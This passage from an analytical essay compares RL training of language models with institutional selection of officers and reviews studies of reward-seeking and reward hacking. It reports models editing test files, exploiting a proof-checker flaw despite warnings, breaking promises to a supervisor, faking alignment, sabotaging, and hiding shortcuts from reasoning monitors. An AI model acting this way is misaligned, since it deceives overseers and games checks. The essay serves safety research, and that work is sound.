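The replicator equation and the policy gradient also differ when two methods earn equal reward. Suppose a model uses one method in 20% of its attempts and another in 10%, both earn full reward, and all other attempts earn nothing. Both methods have an advantage of 0.7. Under the replicator equation, they grow by the same proportion, so the first stays twice as common as the second. Under the policy gradient, the first method's logit rises by 0.14 and the second's by only 0.07. Geodesic proves that, in its model, the more common method keeps growing relative to the other for as long as any worse behaviour remains.

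If the two methods start out equal, chance determines which one prevails. Geodesic's simulated runs diverged most when each update relied on few attempts and changed the model a lot. Two developers could therefore use the same starting model, tasks and rewards and still get models with different habits.

A third difference is that training a model in one situation changes its behaviour in others, because it uses the same weights everywhere. It can start to behave in a situation in ways it never tried there, whereas a promotion board cannot promote rule-breaking officers if its province has none. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes games in which a familiar key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching to the hammer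 under that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

The hammer still had to work in some task. When the switch was rare enough in the models' training text, reinforcement learning only strengthened their preference for the key. So selection needs variation here too, but the variation can come from a different task.

### Traits that the reward does not mention

If officers who speak the local language also tend to break rules, promoting officers for speaking it can fill a service with rule-breakers. Soubki and colleagues call the equivalent in reinforcement learning "trait hitchhiking". They first demonstrated it with a table of 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Rewards depended only on an answer's quality, but they made an irrelevant trait more or less common among the good answers. The trait spread when it was associated with good answers and declined when it was associated with poor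 ones.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only for answering correctly. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. After training, they gave the model wrong suggestions and checked whether changing the suggestion changed its answer. Models whose suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Models whose suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time were hardly affected, and neither was a model trained without suggestions.

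"Hitchhiking" is a slightly loose term here, because the copying itself helped the model earn reward. For a weak model choosing among four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time is a good strategy. Still, the developers never asked for deference to users, and the grader did not check for it.

In Soubki and colleagues' experiments, the Price equation closely matched the measured changes, with a final error below 0.033 in the arithmetic test. This confirms that they could estimate the equation's terms for a language model. But the equation is only an accounting rule, and they don't claim that it can forecast a training run.

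### Turner's argument

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming its goal. His essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, describes an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computation that led the AI to put the rubbish away, probably one about rubbish and bins. If the AI later discovers the button, it has no particular reason to press it, because training has strengthened its tendency to put rubbish away.

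In Turner's view, reward can make a behavior more common without the model wanting reward. Similarly, promoting officers who misread maps spreads the habit, even though none of them crossed a river to win promotion. In principle, a model could get perfect scores using only a list of the right action for every training task.

Turner's argument refutes the claim that training by reward must produce a model that pursues reward, but it doesn't establish that training won't produce one, and his critics mostly make this objection. If reward strengthens whatever thinking led to a high score, it will also strengthen the thought "what will the grader check?" whenever that thought raises the score. This can happen even if the model doesn't care about reward at first, as long as it occasionally has such thoughts.

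Training scores may reveal little about an AI's motives, as Geodesic's model illustrates. The model gives an AI three patterns of thought. With the first, the AI usually fails the task. With the second, it succeeds because it aims to help the user, and with the third, because it aims for a high score. The last two earn identical rewards, so training strengthens both, and whichever was more common at the start comes to dominate. The developer sees the same rising success rate in every run. The difference appears only in new situations, where the AI fails if it is aiming for a high score.

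Reward may not be exactly what such a model pursues. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives that training can favour because they lead to high scores, and argues that reward-seeking is not special among them. One model might pursue the total reward for the current task, while another might pursue the credit that training assigns to a single action. For a developer worried about cheating, these differences matter less than the fact that, under any of these motives, the model's conduct depends on what it expects to score well.

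Selection can therefore produce agents who respond to incentives, so the two effects can operate one after the other. Suppose a service rotates its officers through ten provinces, whose promotion boards reward different things, such as speed, prisoners or tidy accounts. An officer who crosses rivers out of habit does well only where the board rewards it, while one who finds out what each board wants does well in all ten. If the service keeps the officers with the best overall records, it will fill with people who study promotion boards. From then on, a board that changes what it rewards will change its officers' conduct without replacing anybody.

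### When reward-seeking should beat local habits

*Physics of RL* turns this reasoning into a toy model. It sorts every attempt into one of two types, depending on whether the model reasons about its reward. Attempts of either type can eventually reach a perfect score, and the model gets better at whichever type it uses more. Three quantities then determine which type takes over:

- The skill gap is how much better reward-seeking attempts score than the others at the start.
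- Learnability is how quickly each type improves with practice.
- Transfer is how much an improvement in one training environment, such as a set of coding tasks, carries over to another.

When a model is trained in one environment, reward-seeking can prevail over habits specific to that environment if it starts with a higher success rate and the habits don't catch up too fast. It can also prevail if it starts with the same success rate but improves faster. For example, a model that reasons about what the tests check might find a working trick sooner than one that has to find it by chance.

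Transfer between environments matters when training uses many of them. A trick for passing one set of tests may be useless on another, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards could be useful on both. Suppose that a lesson in reward-seeking carries over to every other environment at a tenth of its strength, and a local trick at a hundredth. With 101 environments that contribute equally, training reinforces reward-seeking in each environment 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 times as much as that environment would alone, compared with 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 times for the local trick.

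In the toy model, training on enough different environments can make up for reward-seeking being rare at the start. Each time its starting share falls tenfold, the number of environments needed grows by a roughly constant factor. The same pattern appeared in simulations where the environments differed in difficulty and in their similarity to one another. This pattern depends on reward-seeking having an advantage on average and transferring at least as well as direct skill.

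Those conditions are the weak point of the argument. *Physics of RL* itself lists several unrealistic assumptions, including that getting better at the task directly doesn't help the reward-seeking attempts at all. One commenter objected that reward-seeking may depend on ordinary skill, since knowing what a grader rewards is useless to a model that can't program. Reward-seeking would then be extra work with little benefit. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, transfers well between tasks. Varied training favours general methods, and many of those are what the developer wanted.

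*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research on 3 December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to make such arguments more rigorous. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. The idea that varied training favours reward-seeking remains a hypothesis drawn from the toy model. *Physics of RL* proposes testing this hypothesis on simple language models in which researchers can measure the skill gap, learnability and transfer.

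### What else a model learns when cheating pays

Models can discover cheating by themselves. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also cooperated with malicious users, attempted sabotage and pretended to share its developers' aims, although the training tasks had not rewarded any of this.

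When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. Training rewarded the same cheating in both cases, so the rewards alone can't explain the difference. One explanation is that training strengthens whatever disposition produced the cheating. When the model cheats without permission, that disposition may be a willingness to break rules, but permitted cheating breaks no rule and is compatible with obedience.

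A later Anthropic experiment found a narrower effect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. This "Hacker Opus" cheated freely on graded tasks, but refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

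The prospect of a grade changed what the model did, which could mean that it was seeking reward or that it had a habit of misbehaving whenever a grader was present. To tell these apart, researchers need to change what the grader rewards while leaving the grader in place.

### Giving the same model opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained the copies on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. The documents for one copy described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer the opposite, while the documents for the other copy swapped the two. None of the documents showed an AI acting on these preferences.

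The grader's and users' preferences must conflict. In earlier trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models inferred everyone else's from it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style and inferred that the leadership would want it too. Similarly, a model trying to serve users could adopt the grader's style because it assumed users shared the grader's taste.

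Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did, whether this meant going against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

The researchers also set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish without that tool. This is how often each copy broke its promise:

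| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The two late copies came from the same checkpoint and had the same history of rewards, so a fixed habit can't explain the 78-point gap between them. In both cases the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference, so obedience to the developer can't explain it either. The late checkpoint's honesty depended largely on what it expected to score well. The gap was also much larger late in training than early on, as expected if reinforcement learning produced this trait.

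### Habit and pursuit in models that edit tests

Redwood Research had trained two models that cheated by editing test files, like the one in the opening example. Højmark and colleagues gave them the same documents about coding style. For one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 points to 15. Models that learn the same sort of cheating can therefore differ widely in how strongly they tend to follow the grader.

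*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives examples of both extremes. A model might always mark difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about reward. By contrast, a late o3 checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray note indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

The o3 evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed what the model believed. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous, because they had needed many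 revisions to get the method to work.

Simpler observations are less reliable. A model's written reasoning may mention the grader when the grader doesn't affect its behavior, or omit the grader when it does. Comparing a model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use can also be misleading. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they are being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A reward-seeking model could behave this way if it treated the test as a measure of whether it finished the task.

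Even a clear result would not show why the model pursues high scores. It might pursue them for their own sake or to avoid being retrained. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models are probably closer to pursuing scores for their own sake.

The most informative experiment on the model that edits tests would target the editing itself. Researchers would train one copy on documents saying that graders now read the code and mark down edited tests, while users care only that the tests pass. They would train another copy on documents saying the reverse. They would then check that both copies had learned what the documents said, and would give neither any further reward. If both copies kept editing tests equally often, the editing would be a habit that training had selected. If only the copy that expected a reward for editing continued, the model would be pursuing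 reward.

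## What reduces rule-breaking under each explanation

A model that edits test files to earn a reward should stop once it learns that graders penalize the edits, but one that edits them out of habit will continue until its developer retrains or replaces it.

### Screening and sanction

The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Geoffrey Brennan brought screening and sanction into the theory of institutional design in the 1990s. Pettit argued that designers should first screen for people who need little restraining, because penalties harsh enough to restrain the worst officials can antagonise those who would have complied anyway. Brennan pointed out that a reward can also screen. A university that offers research time as part of its compensation attracts scholars who want to do research, even if the extra time doesn't make anyone work harder.

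In 1999, the political scientist James Fearon applied the same distinction to elections. Voters may use their votes to punish poor performance, which gives politicians a reason to behave well, or to pick the candidate who seems to be a good type. These aims can conflict because, on election day, voters who care about the next term will choose whoever looks better, even if they had meant to punish the incumbent. Fearon showed that even slight differences between candidates can undermine the threat of punishment.

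High command has the same difficulty with a disobedient officer who wins. It may have threatened to dismiss anyone who crosses the river, but if the officer who crossed now looks more capable than any replacement, it will be tempted to keep him, and other officers can foresee this.

### Which agents a penalty changes

Suppose 30 of a service's 100 officers cross a forbidden river. Ten cross because victories bring promotion, ten from a habit that no penalty would change, and ten because their maps put the river in the wrong place. If high command introduces a fine larger than any possible gain, the ten who wanted promotion stop, but the other 20 keep crossing however high the fine is.

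Dismissal reduces rule-breaking by replacing offenders, without changing any offender's conduct. If inspectors catch half of the remaining offenders each year, and high command replaces them with officers who obey, the number of offenders falls from 20 to ten after one year and five after two. Dismissal also prevents some later rule-breaking if the dismissed officers would have trained juniors. But it is wasteful to dismiss the ten with bad maps, who need only better maps.

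A penalty can also encourage ignorance. Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* quotes Thomas Robert Bugeaud, who fought for France in Algeria: "One should burn instructions so as to avoid the temptation of reading them." A court that punishes only wilful disobedience gives officers a reason to follow this advice. Punishing ignorant offenders too would remove that reason, but it would also mean punishing some who could not have known the rule.

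### When the post tempts every newcomer

Removing offenders does little if their replacements face the same temptation and respond in the same way. Suppose 40 of 100 frontier officers exceed their orders in one year, and high command replaces all 40. If the offenders belonged to a type that makes up 10% of recruits, only about four of the replacements will offend. But if the post gives any officer a 40% chance of offending, there will be about 40 offenders again the next year, unless the dismissals deter the others.

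Anderson thinks agents on the frontier wanted to act faster and more aggressively than ministers did mainly because of their position. A minister had to consider other great powers and domestic politics, whereas a governor saw a nearby threat or opportunity. In October 1843 Lord Ellenborough, governor-general of India, justified the recent conquest of Sind to Queen Victoria by saying that the British position in India required measures unsuited to Europe. A more obedient governor-general might have reached the same view after a few months in India.

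Screening was also impractical because empires had many posts to fill, often remote and unprestigious, and could not expect several suitable candidates for each. Sanctions failed because politicians and the public supported successful officers. Closer monitoring, such as the telegraph allowed, applies to whoever holds the post.

AI offers an unusually clear example because a developer can put copies of one model in the same situation. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that any attempt would be detected. In the first hour the agents solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and news of the flaw spread through a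 shared library. The remaining problems appeared to be solved within 27 minutes.

Nine agents deliberately exploited the flaw in the proof checker, and five more resisted at first but joined in after seeing others get ahead. Another 24 declined to use it, some of whom reported the cheats, and 62 never noticed it. So 14 of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw used it despite the warning. If all 100 had the same weights, replacing those 14 with new copies would leave the next group just as likely to cheat. Fixing the flaw would remove the opportunity for all of them.

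Other changes to the situation also reduce rule-breaking. In experiments with recent models, letting a model give up on a task it could not complete substantially reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. However, a model that can easily give up may do so on tasks it could have finished.

### What an imperfect check leaves behind

When rule-breakers do differ from other agents, a check can remove some of them. If it catches a share c of the rule-breakers and never accuses anyone else,

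odds after the check = odds before × (1 − c)

If 100 of a service's 1,000 officers (10%) are rule-breakers, a check that catches half of them leaves 50 among the remaining 950 officers, or 5.3%. A check that catches 80% of them leaves 20 among 920, or 2.2%.

Repeating the check would keep halving the odds if all rule-breakers were equally easy to catch. Usually some are more visible than others. Suppose that half of the 100 are conspicuous, so that each check catches 90% of them, and half are discreet, so that it catches only 10%:

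| Check | Rule-breakers present | Caught | Share caught | Left | Left if all were equally visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 9 | 18% | 41 | 25 |
| 3 | 41 | 4.5 | 11% | 36.5 | 12.5 |

The first check removes nearly all the conspicuous rule-breakers, so 90% of those left for the second check are discreet. The officers have not learned to hide, and the inspectors are as careful as before. Between the first check and the third, the number caught falls by 91% while the number of rule-breakers present falls by 59%, so judging the policy by the number caught would greatly overstate the drop in rule-breaking.

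If checks produce false accusations, repeating them increases the share of dismissed officers who are innocent. Suppose each check also flags 5% of the obedient officers. The first check then dismisses 45 of them along with 50 rule-breakers. In the third check, about 41 of the 45 officers dismissed are innocent.

If the survivors train the next group, their juniors may learn both to break rules and to do so discreetly. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* about AI agents that revise their own weights, memory or tools without a person approving each step. They argue that testing such agents can favour variants that only appear safe, which they call "deceptive evolution". Their claim is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but Ofria's digital organisms show that the process can occur in simple programs without any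 intention to deceive.

Lin and colleagues add that if an agent can rewrite its own structure, it can also change any safety check built into that structure. Keeping the check outside the agent's control would avoid this, but it would also give up some of the autonomy that makes such agents attractive.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In October 2026 Google disclosed what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's safety work on its new model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The figures come from a small training run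 that was not part of any released model.

Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. Engineers who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model's conduct got worse.

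In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the agent to stop mentioning them. The comparison is weaker evidence about why shortcuts became more common, since training rewards a shortcut that works whether or not mentioning it is penalised.

Training would have made silent shortcuts more frequent whether or not the model had decided to hide anything, because the model lost reward for taking a shortcut only when it discussed doing so. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* reports a similar finding by OpenAI in 2025, that penalising an unreleased model for its stated intention to cheat taught it to conceal the intention and keep cheating.

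Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as instead using what the monitors find to repair its training environments. This removes the opportunity to cheat and keeps the model's written reasoning informative. The drawback is that a developer may know exactly when the model cheated and still not use that knowledge to correct it directly. thezvi thinks such policies have so far avoided seriously damaging the usefulness of written reasoning, but that monitoring it is getting harder for other reasons.

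### Changing what earns a reward or a place

If selection favours rule-breaking because the test rewards it, the principal can change the test. In the 20-checkpoint example, repairing the flawed tasks would cut the chance that an exploiter scores highest from 52% to 15%. However, someone has to find the flaws first, and selection on the repaired test will still favour agents that exploit any remaining flaws.

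A developer can also reward good conduct directly. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with invented conversations in which good conduct was difficult. In one, a user demands a risky software update for a fleet of robots to make the robots' lights look brighter for a visitor. The grader rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model got the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

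The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not built from the training conversations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. Another model, which trained only on health conversations for its 5%, cheated less on impossible coding tasks. Its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

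The reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. Rewarding the beneficial traits improved its results on seven of them.

The model also became more cautious. It refused 2.7% of everyday requests, against 1.5% for the comparison model, and 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, against 13.2%. Refusals don't explain all of the gain, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. It did no worse on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

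It is harder to tell whether the model became more honest or better at recognising when a grader rewards honesty. On 16 tests built from real users' conversations, which look less like tests, it still beat the comparison model on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't rule out that awareness of being tested explains some of the improvement. A good way to find out would be to give copies of the model opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

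### Loosening the link between results and retention

A principal that can't fix its measure can give it less weight. Suppose the developer with 20 checkpoints picks at random from those that score above 60, instead of taking the highest scorer. The chance of choosing an exploiter drops from 52% to about 23%. The chosen checkpoint scores about five points lower on average, though some of that difference comes from luck or from exploiting the test.

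Context swapping weakens the link in another way, by giving other learners the benefit of a learner's actions.

In a 2019 model, Smaldino and colleagues studied a related proposal, made by several scientists, to award research grants by lottery. The model has 100 laboratories, which all start with a false-positive rate of 5%, and each study costs one unit of money. As in the 2016 version, new laboratories copy the methods of those with the most papers. At each step, ten laboratories apply for a single grant.

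When funders chose the applicant with the most papers, false-positive rates rose unchecked. A pure lottery slowed the rise, but the outcome was eventually no better. In the terms used for the hundred officers, a lottery multiplies the odds of rule-breaking by one, so funding stops adding to the problem. But it can't offset the copying of prolific laboratories, which still multiplies the odds by more than one.

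Funding the applicant with the lowest false-positive rate worked very well when grants were small enough that laboratories had to keep applying. When one grant paid for 85 studies, early luck mattered more, and methods could eventually decline even under this rule. With small grants, giving even a modest share of funding to the most rigorous applicants and the rest at random also kept false findings low.

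The more practical version is a lottery that admits only laboratories with a false-positive rate below a cut-off. With a lenient cut-off of 30%, the share of published findings that were false was in many cases 60% lower than under a pure lottery.

The cut-off probably can't do this alone. If journals publish only positive results, then under the model's assumptions a laboratory at the 30% limit gets 77% of its findings wrong, only about a sixth less than the 92% for a laboratory whose tests of false hypotheses always come out positive. If journals also publish 40% of negative results, and reviewers block 40% of erroneous ones, the figures become 33% and 87%, a reduction of about 60%.

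When nobody rewarded rigour, very effective peer reviewers kept false findings out of journals, but laboratories' methods stayed bad because the laboratories that submitted the most still published the most and produced the most successors. The same could happen if a developer blocks a model's bad answers before users see them and then builds the next model from the same weights.

Funding rigour has considerable drawbacks, because the most careful laboratories publish less and their research may be dull. In the model, funders know each laboratory's exact false-positive rate, whereas real reviewers would need a lot of time to estimate it, and applicants could game an automated estimate. The model also assumes that all research needs grants and that rigour doesn't slow research down. Smaldino and colleagues expect the remedies to work less well if it does. The lottery is therefore useful in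 addition to a measure of rigour, even a rough one, but is a poor replacement for it.

### Breaking inheritance

A principal can also stop rule-breakers from passing on their habits, for example by having outside officers train a victorious general's juniors. An AI developer can build each model from an older checkpoint known to be free of rule-breaking.

Breaking inheritance, by returning to a clean starting point each time, limits the damage to one round of selection. If the developer in the checkpoint example does this, the chance that the chosen model exploits the test stays at 52% in every generation. If the developer builds on the previous winner instead, the chance reaches 89% by the third generation. Breaking inheritance is therefore most useful when selection is weak in each round but repeated many times. It does not reduce selection for whatever the current test favours.

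Going back to an earlier version also discards everything useful that the successor would have inherited, which is why OpenAI did not go back further when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Lin and colleagues describe a similar "capability ratchet" in self-evolving agents, where a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the agent's library for all later generations. They also note that deleting a line from an agent's memory is easier than undoing a particular change to its weights.

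Good habits also persist through later training. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained their beneficial model to give bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without reinforcement learning. Because the two models differed in whether they had any reinforcement learning, the smaller drop may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial training. The researchers warn that training could entrench harmful dispositions in the same way, so a developer should find out which habits a model has before making them harder to remove.
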